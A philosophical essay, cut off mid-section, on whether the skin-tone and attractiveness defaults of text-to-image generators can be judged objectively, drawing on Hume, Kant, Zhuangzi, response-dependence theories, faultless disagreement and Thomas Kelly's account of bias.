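# Whether attractiveness and skin-tone defaults in image generators can be judged objectively or only relative to cultural standards

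## What a default face is, and what "objective" can mean

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. If the prompt is only "a person", the generator must supply the skin colour, apparent age and attractiveness of the face, because any realistic picture of a face shows all three. Critics say these defaults are biased towards light skin and conventional good looks. That criticism seems to assume there is a correct default from which the pictures depart, and it is far from obvious that there is one. People may be able to judge the pictures objectively, or each culture may only be able to judge them by its own standards.

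A generator's *default* is the pattern in what it supplies, over many images, for a feature the prompt leaves open. The default for skin tone is P(tone | "a person"), the frequency of each tone when the prompt is only those words. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) found the same notion in several of the 36 papers it reviewed and named it "bias in default generation". A default belongs to a particular prompt and a particular version of a system, and it does not limit what the system can do. A generator may draw an excellent portrait of an elderly dark-skinned man when a user requests one, yet never draw such a man when asked for "a person". Longer prompts also have defaults, since "a male computer programmer" specifies sex but not skin tone.

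A single image can hardly be biased in this way, because a picture of a pale young woman is a correct response to "a person", as is a picture of anybody else. (A single image can go wrong in other ways, by caricaturing its subject or by giving a named person the wrong face.) Only repeated images can distinguish a default from chance. If a generator drew light-skinned people exactly half the time, one light-skinned face would be unsurprising, but ten in a row would turn up only about once in a thousand tries.

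*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Balestri ran each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times on each generator. An automated classifier labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 people white. The classifier guesses race from appearance and does not measure skin colour, but it would have to be wrong about a very large share of the images for the pattern to disappear. OpenAI has since released newer image models. Its safety document for one of them, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, gives no figures on what kinds of people the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify.

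### How a generator comes to have a default

The pattern builds up in stages, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a technical report by the developer HiDream.ai, describes all of them for one system. The company first gathered pictures from the public web and from licensed collections, so the kinds of faces that people publish most had the most influence on the model. It then used an aesthetic scoring model to remove pictures "with poor visual appeal". Such a scorer reflects the taste of the particular people whose ratings it learned from, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) argues of a widely used one. After the main training, HiDream.ai trained the model further on several hundred thousand selected images, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a high score, with aesthetic quality as part of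 the score. A Tencent team also used an aesthetic reward in *WeLM-Image* (2026). Many developers take their scores from models that predict which of several pictures a human would prefer, but a human asked to choose the better picture may be choosing the better-looking person, a confusion that *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines. Finally, when someone uses the system, a language model rewrites their few words into a fuller description before the image is generated.

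Prompt rewriting can determine what face appears before the image model starts work. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explained that a language model would expand a vague request by "filling in interesting details". The language model follows the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied how those instructions can introduce a sex or an ethnicity that the user never mentioned. A developer can also use them to widen the default, by telling the language model to vary the people it describes. Newer systems do more at this stage. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), that model's "thinking mode" can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before it produces the picture.

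An image model may also exaggerate patterns in its training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharpening effect, in which a model defaults to the most probable kind of person for a given word and draws that kind more often than the training pictures warrant. A default face may therefore not reflect how often such faces appear online, and it may not be something anyone chose. For example, a team that filters out ugly photographs may only intend to remove blur and bad lighting, and have no view about which faces should remain.

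### The terms of the dispute

Most complaints about default faces involve colorism or lookism. *Colorism* is treating or valuing people unequally based on how light or dark their skin is. Unlike racism, it also occurs within a single racial group, as when a family favors the lighter-skinned of two sisters. *Lookism* is treating people unequally based on how attractive others judge them to be. For example, an employer with two equally good applicants might hire the better-looking one.

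Drawing an imaginary person doesn't deny anyone a job, so critics usually accuse image generators of *representational harm*, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed rather than by denying it goods or opportunities. Critics also count leaving a group out as this kind of harm, such as when dark-skinned people never appear in response to a request for "a person", even if no individual has lost money.

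Showing a skew in looks or skin tone requires a way to order faces. An *attractiveness rating* is a score given to a face, under some standard of looks, by human raters or by a model trained on their scores. The scale can vary even within one study. Mannering and colleagues asked participants to rate faces from 0 to 100, used one existing set of photographs with beauty labels from 1 to 5 and another with yes-or-no labels, and trained a model on the yes-or-no labels to produce scores between 0 and 1. All of these scores and labels derive from people's reactions to faces.

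A *skin-tone scale* is an ordered set of categories for skin colour. The dermatologist behind the Fitzpatrick scale designed its six types to describe how skin responds to the sun. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his ten-tone scale to cover the world's range of skin tones better. A researcher can place a generated face on either scale by averaging the colour of the skin in the image and finding the nearest reference colour.

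Finally, a *reference distribution* is the mix of people, real or ideal, with which someone compares a generator's outputs. Smith and colleagues found two in common use. One gives every group an equal share, regardless of the real numbers. The other copies an outside record, such as a census or a table of who works in which occupation. They also distinguish a measured skew, which is a description, from a failure of fairness, which presupposes a norm. People often use "bias" for both, but evidence that a generator draws few dark-skinned people does not by itself establish that it draws too few.

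### Four senses of "objective"

"Objective" has at least four meanings in arguments about default faces, and people switch between them without noticing. An example of such a default would be a generator nearly always responding to "a person" with a pale, young, symmetrical face.

A claim is *observer-independent* if it is true whatever anyone feels or thinks about it. Some claims about the imagined generator's pictures are of this kind, such as claims about pixel colour or facial symmetry, which a program can measure. The cutoff for "pale" is a convention, but once it is set, everyone who applies it will get the same count, whether or not they like the pictures. Youth is more difficult, because a generated person has no date of birth, so "young" can only mean that the face looks young to somebody. People who think beauty consists in a beholder's response will say that no claim about whether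 the faces are beautiful is observer-independent. Others think that such claims can be, and that a whole society could be mistaken about them.

A judgement is *agreed* if observers of different backgrounds judge alike. Agreement is a matter of degree, and we can measure it by showing the same faces to people in Lagos, Seoul and Oslo and comparing their answers. They might agree that the faces are young but disagree about whether they are good-looking. Either agreement or observer-independence can exist without the other. Nearly everyone enjoys the taste of sugar, but the enjoyment still depends on a taster. Historians may never agree on the date of a battle, even though it took place on a particular day. We also need to explain agreement before giving it much weight. Raters on three continents may judge alike because human beings share a response to faces, or because they grew up with the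 same films and advertisements.

An output is *accurate to a reference* if it matches a stated person, population or record. The important word is "stated". Suppose that 90% of the imagined generator's faces are light, 8% medium and 2% dark. A simple measure of its distance from a reference distribution is D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the share of category i in the images and qᵢ is its share in the reference. D is also the smallest fraction of the images that would have to change for the two to match. With invented figures for three possible references, the result looks like this:

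| | Light | Medium | Dark | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's images | 90% | 8% | 2% | |
| A mostly light-skinned country | 85% | 12% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.57 |
| A mostly medium- and dark-skinned country | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.70 |

The images are the same in every row, but five in a hundred would have to change to match the light-skinned country and seventy to match the other. The mismatch can be calculated once someone has chosen a reference, but that choice can't be settled by calculation. Park and colleagues, for instance, score a generator by its distance from a uniform distribution, which makes equal shares the reference. OpenAI conceded in its DALL·E 3 card that its choice of default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

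A judgement is *binding on everyone* if it rests on a norm that holds regardless of what a person's culture accepts. Most people think table manners are a local matter and that torture is wrong everywhere. The question is which kind of norm applies to the imagined generator. Someone who says it would be wrong to present pale young people as the standard human being, even in a society where almost everybody is content with that, is claiming a norm that binds everyone. A relativist replies that the objection has force only for people whose own standards already support it. Neither counting pixels nor running a survey will settle this, since a survey measures what people accept and the dispute is over whether their acceptance matters.

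A person can consistently say yes in one of these senses and no in another. For example, someone who thinks beauty exists only in the eye of the beholder will deny that the attractiveness of the generator's faces is an observer-independent fact. She can still expect raters everywhere to agree about the faces, hold that the images badly misrepresent the world's population, and believe that it is wrong in every society to treat dark skin as a departure from the normal. Someone else may think that beauty is as real as height and that these faces have it, but that the company has wronged nobody because no norm requires a picture of "a person" to resemble any particular population. If these two people argue about whether the default is "objectively" biased, they may be disagreeing about different questions until one of them asks which sense the other means.

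### Why skin tone and attractiveness need separate treatment

Skin tone and attractiveness, which critics often mention together, relate differently to all four senses of "objective" because skin tone has a physical basis and attractiveness is a judgement. Pigment in the skin absorbs light, and an instrument held against a living person's arm can measure how much is reflected without relying on anyone's opinion. Skin tone is harder to measure in a photograph, where the lighting and camera alter the colour, and harder still in a generated picture, where there was no real skin to begin with. Even so, two people who disagree about the tone of a generated face are disagreeing about light, colour and where to draw the line between categories.

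An instrument can measure the skin tone of someone's arm without a rater, but measuring attractiveness requires raters. Software can measure symmetry or the distance between the eyes, but only people's reactions connect those measurements with good looks. Even if there are facts about beauty that don't depend on anyone's response, raters are still the only way to detect them. This affects what can serve as a reference. A survey could in principle establish how skin tones are distributed in a country's population. It could also establish how a panel rates that population's faces, but a panel with different tastes might produce a different distribution of ratings for the same faces. It is also unclear what "equal shares" would mean for looks, or why anyone should want as many faces at the bottom of a rating scale as in the middle.

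The argument over skin tone is mainly about which mix of people a generator should draw, though measurement is also difficult. For attractiveness, we must first ask whether any default can be correct. The two issues overlap in practice. If a beauty standard favours light skin, raters who apply it will score paler faces higher, and a developer who tunes a model on those scores may lighten its default face without ever specifying skin colour.

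## Philosophical arguments about whether beauty is a matter of fact

A default face can be correct about beauty only if there are facts about beauty. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what those facts might be. Suppose the developer of the imagined generator defends its pale, young, symmetrical default face by calling it beautiful. Depending on the account, that claim might be true, false, true only for some people, or not the kind of claim that can be true.

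### Zhuangzi's fish

One of the oldest arguments that beauty is relative is in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese book whose earliest parts date from around the fourth century BCE. In the Chinese Text Project's version of the chapter *The Adjustment of Controversies*, a questioner asks Wang Ni whether there is anything that all creatures agree in approving. Wang Ni replies that a man who sleeps in a damp place gets a bad back but an eel doesn't, and that deer eat grass while owls and crows enjoy mice. People considered Mao Qiang and Li Ji the most beautiful of women, he says, but fish dived at the sight of them, birds flew away and deer ran. He asks whether people, fish, birds or deer know what is truly attractive.

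Beauty is only one example in this passage's argument about knowledge. Peng (2020) points out that historians of Chinese aesthetics do not count *mei*, the word for beauty, among its core concepts, although Western philosophers have constantly argued about beauty. The passage does use *mei* as a verb, describing Mao Qiang and Li Ji as women whom people *mei*, or find beautiful.

The deer example refutes the claim that a beautiful face would attract every creature with eyes. But a deer would run from any face the generator drew, whether it was the default or a darker or plainer one, so the example doesn't settle the dispute about human taste. All humans could share one taste even if no deer shared it. Beauty could also be relative to a species and still be a matter of fact, just as it is a fact about people that damp beds hurt them, even if damp beds don't hurt eels.

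Wang Ni finds approval and disapproval so tangled that he doesn't see how he could tell them apart. This is a doubt about what anyone can know, not a claim that every taste is equally right. An earlier passage in the chapter goes further. In the light of the Dao, the underlying way of things, a leper and the famous beauty Xi Shi belong to the same category. On that view, an image generator's default face is no better or worse than any other.

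### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how beauty could depend on feeling while some judgements of it were still better than others. He began with the proverb that it is pointless to dispute about tastes. The reasoning behind it is that a belief can be false because it refers to something beyond itself, but a feeling of pleasure does not, so a thousand people may feel differently about one object without anyone being mistaken. Hume observed, however, that nobody holds to the proverb when the difference in quality is large. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

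Hume's solution was that human nature makes people enjoy much the same qualities, but that most people are in a poor state to detect them. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at them both, but when the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Both men had detected something that was really in the cask, even though their pleasure in the wine was subjective.

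According to Hume, a good judge has good sense, a delicate feeling for small differences, practice, wide experience of comparing things, and no prejudice. He took the standard of beauty to be the joint verdict of people with all five qualities. He raised the objection that we can't recognise such people unless we already know what is beautiful, and answered that who has the qualities is a question of fact. Other people can investigate whether a critic has practice or a prejudice, even if they argue about it for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns against concentrating on this one late essay at the expense of the rest of his philosophy.

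Hume was writing mainly about poems and speeches, but we can apply his test for a good judge to pictures of people. A practised judge might notice that the default face has skin without pores, or that the light falls on the nose from one side and on the hair from the other. The test could also disqualify some of the people whose ratings go into an aesthetic scorer. Hume warned that a hurried first look confuses the judgement, and that only someone who has weighed works "admired in different ages and nations" can rank a new one. A rater who scores hundreds of faces in an afternoon, nearly all of them from one country, has not looked long enough or compared widely enough to meet that standard.

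Hume thought that even ideal judges would disagree about some things, because they would differ in temperament and in the customs of their time and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Where neither side is at fault, Hume thought, no standard can decide between them. If a preference for pale skin is a difference of this kind, people who grew up admiring pale skin and people who grew up admiring dark skin are both judging without error, and an image generator's default to pale skin reflects one blameless taste among others. If the preference is a prejudice, people who hold it don't qualify as ideal judges.

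Hume's rule for telling the two apart is a moral one. He thought we should accept the ruffs in our ancestors' portraits, because fashions in dress are harmless, but need not share the feelings of a poet who presents cruelty as admirable. Whether a taste for pale skin is more like a harmless fashion or more like cruelty depends on where it came from and how it affects people with dark skin, and an expert on pictures has no special authority on those questions. Hume's own writing shows how hard it is to recognize one's own prejudices. In this essay he assumed that a crude painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and in a note to another essay he wrote that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to whites.

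### Kant's average figure

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), agreed that beauty is a matter of feeling, but he did not think people's actual feelings could set the standard. Someone who calls a thing beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree with her. She can't prove it, because no rule leads from a description of the thing to its beauty. She can't establish it with a survey either, because even if all times and peoples liked the same forms, that would be only weak evidence of something shared in human nature, and it would not follow that anyone ought to like them. On this view, a developer who reports that 90% of users liked the default face has described the users' preferences but has not shown that the face is beautiful.

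Kant thought that one of the two parts of the ideal of human beauty was the "normal idea", a mental picture of the typical figure. He suggested that someone who has seen a thousand grown men might form it by letting the images fall on top of one another. The area where most of them overlap gives the average height and breadth, which he called the stature of a beautiful man. Calculating the mean of the thousand heights would give the same answer, and the average head and nose come about in a similar way. Because people in different places see different figures, he concluded that Africans, Chinese and Europeans must have different normal ideas of human beauty.

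The normal idea resembles a model trained on pictures, up to a point. Suppose skin lightness is measured from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest), and a collection of 1,000 pictures shows 900 people at 70 and 100 people at 40. The average is (900 × 70 + 100 × 40) / 1,000 = 67. If 100 people were at 70 and 900 at 40, it would be 43. The average depends entirely on who is in the pictures, just as the normal idea depends on the country.

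But nobody in the first collection has a skin tone of 67. An image model learns how often different kinds of face occur and then draws particular ones, so a faithful model would draw people at 70 nine times out of ten and people at 40 the rest of the time. A model with the sharpening effect that Smith and colleagues described would almost always draw people at 70, so its default is closer to the most common face than to the average one. The model's "country" also differs from any real one, because nobody lives among people in the proportions in which they appear online, and a developer may remove unappealing pictures before training.

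Kant called a figure that matches the normal idea "merely correct", meaning that it breaks none of the conditions a beautiful human figure has to meet, but is not beautiful for that reason alone. He thought a perfectly regular face ordinarily conveys nothing, because it has nothing characteristic of a particular person. People who complain that generated faces look generic are making much the same point. The other part of the ideal is the visible expression of moral qualities, such as goodness of heart, strength or peace. A painter, and perhaps a generator, can give an invented face a kind expression, but regular features and clear skin alone would not express such qualities.

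Kant also thought that some people disagree about beauty because they are judging different things. One person may admire a generated portrait as an arrangement of light and colour, without thinking about what it depicts, while another judges it as a picture of a human being. Kant would have said that both can be right. An aesthetic scorer that gives the portrait a single number does not separate the two judgments.

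### Response-dependence

Hume compared beauty to colour. We call the colour that an object has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if we think that colour exists only in the mind. Philosophers have since turned the comparison into a definition, and King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, describes a version in which the response is pleasure as the default view in aesthetics. The general form is:

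x is beautiful if and only if x would elicit response R from subjects S in conditions C.

Red can be defined as the color that gives people with normal sight the experience of seeing red in ordinary daylight. A beautiful face might similarly be defined as one that a specified group of viewers would enjoy looking at on a good screen, when sober and unhurried. This definition makes beauty depend on viewers without making every opinion about it right. We could find out whether a face would please those viewers under those conditions, and somebody who is drunk or distracted may get it wrong.

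Most of the difficulty is in choosing S, the group whose responses determine what is beautiful. The default face may well count as beautiful if S is the adults of a city where people prize pale skin, but it may not if S is the adults of a city where people prize dark skin. Letting S be everybody causes a different problem. Kölbel (2016) points out in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* that the definition needs the subjects to respond alike, and if they never do, nothing is beautiful. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of liking a certain face, the chance that all of them like it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. We could require only a majority, but then someone has to decide how large a majority, and everyone outside it is wrong by definition.

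Another option is to accept that some faces might be neither beautiful nor ugly, such as a face that delights half the world and repels the other half. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, made a similar allowance for moral wrongness. He accepted that an action might be neither permissible nor impermissible if some of the subjects approve of it and others don't, though he thought the account would be implausible if there were too many such cases.

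His main argument concerns what happens if we fix S permanently. If S is whoever belongs to a society at the time, the verdict changes as the people change. A society whose members came to approve of torture for fun would thereby make it permissible. Similarly, a successful advertising campaign for skin-lightening cream would make pale faces more beautiful, not just more popular. We could block this by fixing S as the adults alive in 2026, with the tastes they have now. Later campaigns could then change what people like without changing which faces are beautiful.

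Vallentyne objects that S then has no real role in the theory. The adults of 2026 respond to certain features, perhaps symmetry and smooth skin, and "beautiful" now means having those features. "Water" is similar. People first identified water as the clear stuff in rivers, but the word refers to H₂O, and would still do so if something else came to flow in the rivers. A theory that began by tying beauty to human responses has become a form of objectivism, in which the responses only identify the features.

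An aesthetic scorer trained on people's ratings gives a face the same score whoever is looking at it, which can make the score seem objective. The score is independent of the observer, as a thermometer reading is, but nothing in the training shows that the people who gave the ratings were the right ones to set the standard.

King distinguishes the claim that a thing *would* please people from the claim that it *merits* their pleasure. It would be surprising if a great many normal people in normal conditions were wrong about what is red, but they could well be wrong about what is beautiful. So perhaps a face is beautiful if pleasure is a fitting response to it. A critic of the default could then argue that raters enjoy pale faces more than those faces merit, and that dark faces merit a pleasure the raters do not feel. But this definition no longer explains beauty by ordinary facts about psychology.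 We would need to know what makes pleasure fitting, and people who disagree about whether a face is beautiful will probably disagree about that too.

### Disagreement without fault

Bob thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than the Swedish actress Mai Zetterling, and Paul thinks that she wasn't. Both men have seen the films and considered the matter. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, uses this example to introduce a puzzle. A faultless disagreement is one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think this can happen with matters of taste, but there is a short argument that it can't:

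- If Kelly was prettier, Paul believes something untrue.
- If Kelly was not prettier, Bob believes something untrue.
- It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
- So either Bob or Paul has made a mistake.

One reply is that the two men don't disagree. "Kelly was prettier" means "I prefer Kelly", so each is correctly reporting his own preference. But people who argue about beauty think they are disagreeing. If Bob had only reported a preference, Paul could have accepted the report without changing his own view. Kölbel adds that a person who changes her mind about a painter can call her old opinion false, even though she did prefer him at the time. She couldn't do this if the opinion had only been a report of her preference. Replacing "I prefer" with "my group's standards favor" leads to the same problem. A Nigerian and a Norwegian who argued about the default face would be talking about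 different standards, so they wouldn't be contradicting each other.

A realist accepts the argument and says that either Bob or Paul is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this treats their dispute like one over how many people are in the room. A milder realist can say that both men judged as well as anyone could, but that one still ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling too, since it is hard to see how a flawless method could lead to a falsehood. Schafer (2011), however, argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the faultlessness of disputes about taste is compatible with realism. *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* also resists the step from faultless disagreement to relativism.

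Kölbel's own answer is that truth is relative. Bob believes the same proposition that Paul denies, but it is true from one perspective and false from another, and a person is mistaken only if he believes something that is false from his own perspective. John MacFarlane developed a related view in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), which argues that a claim's truth depends on the perspective of whoever assesses it, even years later. On this view, a woman who called the default face the loveliest in the world at twenty but finds it insipid at fifty should take the remark back, not just say that her tastes have changed.

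Critics doubt that this leaves people enough to disagree about. If Bob knows that his claim is true from his perspective and false from Paul's, it isn't clear why he should keep arguing. MacFarlane replies that the two claims cannot both be accurate as assessed from any one perspective, so each man has to reject what the other says. That makes their claims contradictory, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep arguing. A better reason is that not every disagreement about beauty is faultless. Bob may have forgotten what Zetterling looked like, as Kölbel notes, and looking at her picture again could change his mind. Likewise, someone who has seldom seen a good photograph of a dark-skinned person may be wrong about which faces would please him.

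In his later paper, Kölbel gives a separate definition for each judge, under which a person is correct to call something beautiful if and only if it would give that person a certain kind of delight in favourable conditions. He says people's tastes are still similar because they have similar psychology, experiences, education and social groups.

### Whether a worldwide ideal would be correct

Naomi Wolf, an American writer, argued in *The Beauty Myth* (1990) that standards of female beauty are not universal or fixed, and that they serve political and economic purposes. In her view, as women gained legal rights and entered the professions, increasingly demanding beauty standards helped to hold them back by taking up their money, time and confidence. Her argument is a reason to distrust anyone who presents an image generator's default face as simply what beauty is. It doesn't show that the face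 isn't beautiful, because companies can profit from tastes people already had.

In *Black Is Beautiful* (2016), the philosopher Paul C. Taylor examines how racism has worked through judgements about bodies, with light skin and straight hair ranked near the top and dark skin near the bottom. The slogan in his title contradicted that ranking, which many black people had learned to apply to themselves. The history of a taste matters more here than in Wolf's argument, because if raters mark a face down due to a ranking that grew up alongside slavery and colonial rule, they fail Hume's requirement of freedom from prejudice, and their low scores are poor evidence of how beautiful the face is. Taylor also discusses how someone can love black bodies while hating black people. A generator that drew beautiful dark-skinned people by default might therefore correct the ranking of looks without changing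 how anyone treats the people it depicts.

Heather Widdows, a British philosopher, argues in *Perfect Me* (2018) that local beauty ideals are converging on a global one, under which people should be thin, firm, smooth and young. She does not think this is simply a white ideal that everyone else has adopted, because almost nobody meets it without effort, and while some dark-skinned people lighten their skin, many pale people tan theirs. She also argues that the ideal has become an ethical one, in that people feel they ought to live up to it and think less of themselves when they fail. If she is right, the imagined default face is young and smooth enough for the global ideal but too pale.

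Experiments can measure how far people agree about faces, but even complete agreement would need interpreting. A thousand clocks showing the same time are good evidence of the time if their owners each set them by the sun, but only as reliable as a single clock if the owners all copied that one. Hume was impressed that Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome, still pleased them in Paris and London after two thousand years of changes in government, religion and language. An ideal of beauty that reached everyone within a few decades, through the same films and apps, has not passed that kind of test. Kant held that no amount of agreement could show that people ought to agree.

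Convergence would make the ideal correct if S is everybody, with whatever tastes they have at the time, because a face that came to please everybody would then become beautiful. But anyone with enough influence over what people see could then make an ideal correct. If S is instead everybody with the tastes they had at some earlier date, the same convergence makes no difference. On Kölbel's account, everyone could correctly call the face beautiful, and they could easily mistake its beauty for a fact that held independently of their tastes.

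Image generators might add to the convergence. If people form their idea of a normal figure from the figures they see, as Kant supposed, generated figures now contribute to that idea. People who grow up seeing the default face could later rate it highly for that reason, and a developer could cite their ratings as evidence that the default was right.

### What a critic can say against a default

A critic who says that the default face is not really beautiful may mean that qualified judges would tire of it, that it lacks the features some fixed group responds to, or that it doesn't merit the pleasure people take in it. Each of these claims would correct the developer's, but the critic would have to defend the standard it depends on. A follower of Kölbel can also say that the face isn't beautiful, and may be right, but must allow that the developer could be right to say that it is, while Wang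 Ni would decline to judge.

It is easier to criticise the raters, because a developer could publish facts about who they were, how long they looked, and what range of faces they had seen before. These facts matter to a relativist as well as to Hume, since a rushed rater may misjudge even their own preferences.

Nearly all of these views also support an objection to generalizing from one panel's tastes. A developer who has tuned a model to please one panel has evidence about what pleases that panel, but needs a further argument to call the result beautiful without saying to whom. The developer might argue that the panel had the qualities of good judges, or that its members respond as everyone else does. The objection doesn't show that some other face would be better, and it also applies to a developer who tuned a model to please a different panel.

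The arguments of Wolf, Taylor and Widdows let a critic accept that the default face is beautiful and still object to showing it to everyone who asks for a person. That objection depends more on a view about what people owe one another than on a theory of beauty. The prompt was "a person", not "a beautiful person", so even if a developer could prove that the default face was beautiful, they would still have to explain why the generator should show a beautiful person.

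## Philosophical arguments about what would make a generated person biased

If a portrait of Abraham Lincoln leaves out the mole on his cheek, anyone with a photograph of him can point to the mistake. A generated picture of "a person" depicts no one in particular, so it can't get anyone's face wrong. Someone who calls a set of such pictures biased has to say what else they get wrong, and that depends on what bias is.

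### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word to the game of lawn bowls, in which each ball had extra weight on one side and so rolled in a curve. The curve is a distortion only relative to a straight path. Kelly likewise holds that bias "involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", as quoted in a Public Discourse review (2023). The norm must be genuine, and a custom doesn't qualify just by being common, so pale faces would not be correct merely because every generator on the market drew them.

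A criminal court is supposed to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that makes scattered mistakes falls short of this standard without being biased, but a judge who assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty is biased, because the resulting mistakes run in one direction. An image generator's defaults are systematic by definition, so the hard part of judging whether they are biased is finding a genuine norm from which they depart.

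A developer can't refute a charge of bias by showing that the model learned correctly from its pictures. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that a person can count as biased because of their social environment, even if their thinking works perfectly. A model that faithfully reproduces a skewed collection of photographs is in much the same position. Conversely, a bad method can produce a good result. Public Discourse gives the example of a hypothetical pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city that happens to mirror the whole United States.

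Kelly's account also explains why arguments about default faces so often go unresolved. Kelly (2023) points out in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* that accusations of bias frequently provoke counter-accusations, because people judge each other by the norms they themselves accept. Suppose 70% of a country's people have light skin, and a generator sold there draws light-skinned people 70% of the time. Ann thinks all groups should appear equally often, so she says the generator favours light skin. The developer switches to equal shares, and Ben, who thinks pictures should match the population, says the generator is now biased against light skin. Both may be well informed and reasoning properly, but each will see the other's preferred default as biased.

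Ann and Ben aren't necessarily both right. If Ben's norm is genuine and Ann's isn't, only Ben's accusation is true. Kelly's account predicts who will call what biased, but it leaves open whether any norm for default faces binds everyone. Agreement doesn't settle the matter either, because people who agree may share a bias. Kelly remarks that Thomas Jefferson, who praised George Washington's freedom from bias, could not see the biases that the two men shared.

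### The mistaken referee

Some systematic departures from a standard don't seem to be biases. A person may always mispronounce a certain word, or always make the same error in long division. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee. When a defender steps sideways into the path of a player with the ball and they collide, the foul is the defender's, but this referee always calls it on the player with the ball, whichever team that player is on. His errors are systematic, so he counts as biased under Kelly's definition, but the reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent.

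An image generator that put six fingers on every hand would depart systematically from a standard of correctness, but few people would call it biased. They might if the extra finger appeared only on dark-skinned hands. This suggests that people usually call something biased when they think it fails to treat like cases alike, which Kelly calls a violation of symmetry.

Whether a case violates symmetry depends on which groups we compare. A referee might treat two teams alike but be consistently harder on attackers than on defenders, which an attacker could reasonably call a bias. Similarly, a generator might make dark-skinned and light-skinned people equally good-looking but hardly ever draw a plain person of any skin tone. An audit that compared only skin tones would miss the lack of plain people.

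Kelly defends his account as an *explication*, which tidies up a messy concept for theoretical use and may depart from ordinary speech at the margins. The reviewer replies that some of the departures are not marginal. For example, people who regularly make a certain mistake in logic are reasoning badly, but hardly anyone would call them biased for that reason alone.

### Whether "bias" is always a criticism

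Kelly also distinguishes two senses of "biased". In the pejorative sense, calling a judge biased criticises her. In the non-pejorative sense, a coin is biased if it lands on heads more often than a fair coin would, which implies no criticism. Antony (2022) treats the non-pejorative sense as basic, arguing that a bias is fundamentally just a bent or tendency.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing pejorative from non-pejorative senses of "bias" fails to protect Kelly's account from its counterexamples, and he doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. The disagreement affects how to read a report that a generator is "biased towards light skin". If Antony is right, the report may only describe a tendency. If Berker's doubt is correct,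 the report is already a criticism, and the researcher should tell readers which norm the generator violates. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting a skew and then arguing separately that it is wrong.

The neutral sense of "bias" fits generators unusually well in one respect, because a prompt does not determine a single image. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) gives a functional account, on which a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. A shaded disc could depict a bump or a dent, and we see one of them because our visual system assumes that light comes from above. The prompt "a person" is also compatible with countless faces, so something else has to make the model favour some of them. On this account, a generator with no bias could not produce any particular face, just as Buridan's ass starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason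 to choose either.

Kelly objects that many typical cases of bias don't involve filling a gap in the evidence, such as when a judge convicts against overwhelming evidence. But a generator does fill a gap, so Johnson's account may be right about default faces even if it is wrong about judges. It would then be pointless to demand a default with no tendency, and we would have to ask which tendencies are acceptable. We can't answer that from the functional account without also appealing to a norm.

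Whether a generated person is biased may depend on whether we apply a statistical or an ethical norm. Seppälä (2022) discusses experiments in which people act on stereotypes. A critic had argued that this behaviour might not be a statistical error, since a stereotype can carry information. Seppälä replies that researchers may still have an ethical reason to call it biased, because it reflects discrimination that is illegal and morally wrong. Likewise, an image generator's default face could be a good statistical guess even if generating it wrongs someone.

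### Matching the population

One candidate norm is that generated people should resemble real ones. Viewers learn from pictures, and someone who has never been to Brazil will form an idea of Brazilians from a hundred generated pictures of them. If the pictures match the country's population, that idea will be roughly true. The norm also prevents developers from using the default to promote their own tastes, and outsiders can check whether developers comply, as some audits do with census data.

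The accuracy norm works best when the prompt names a population. "A person" could mean anyone alive, anyone in the user's country, or anyone who has ever lived, and these groups have different mixes of skin tone. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) give three arguments that accuracy is the wrong goal even when the population is clear.

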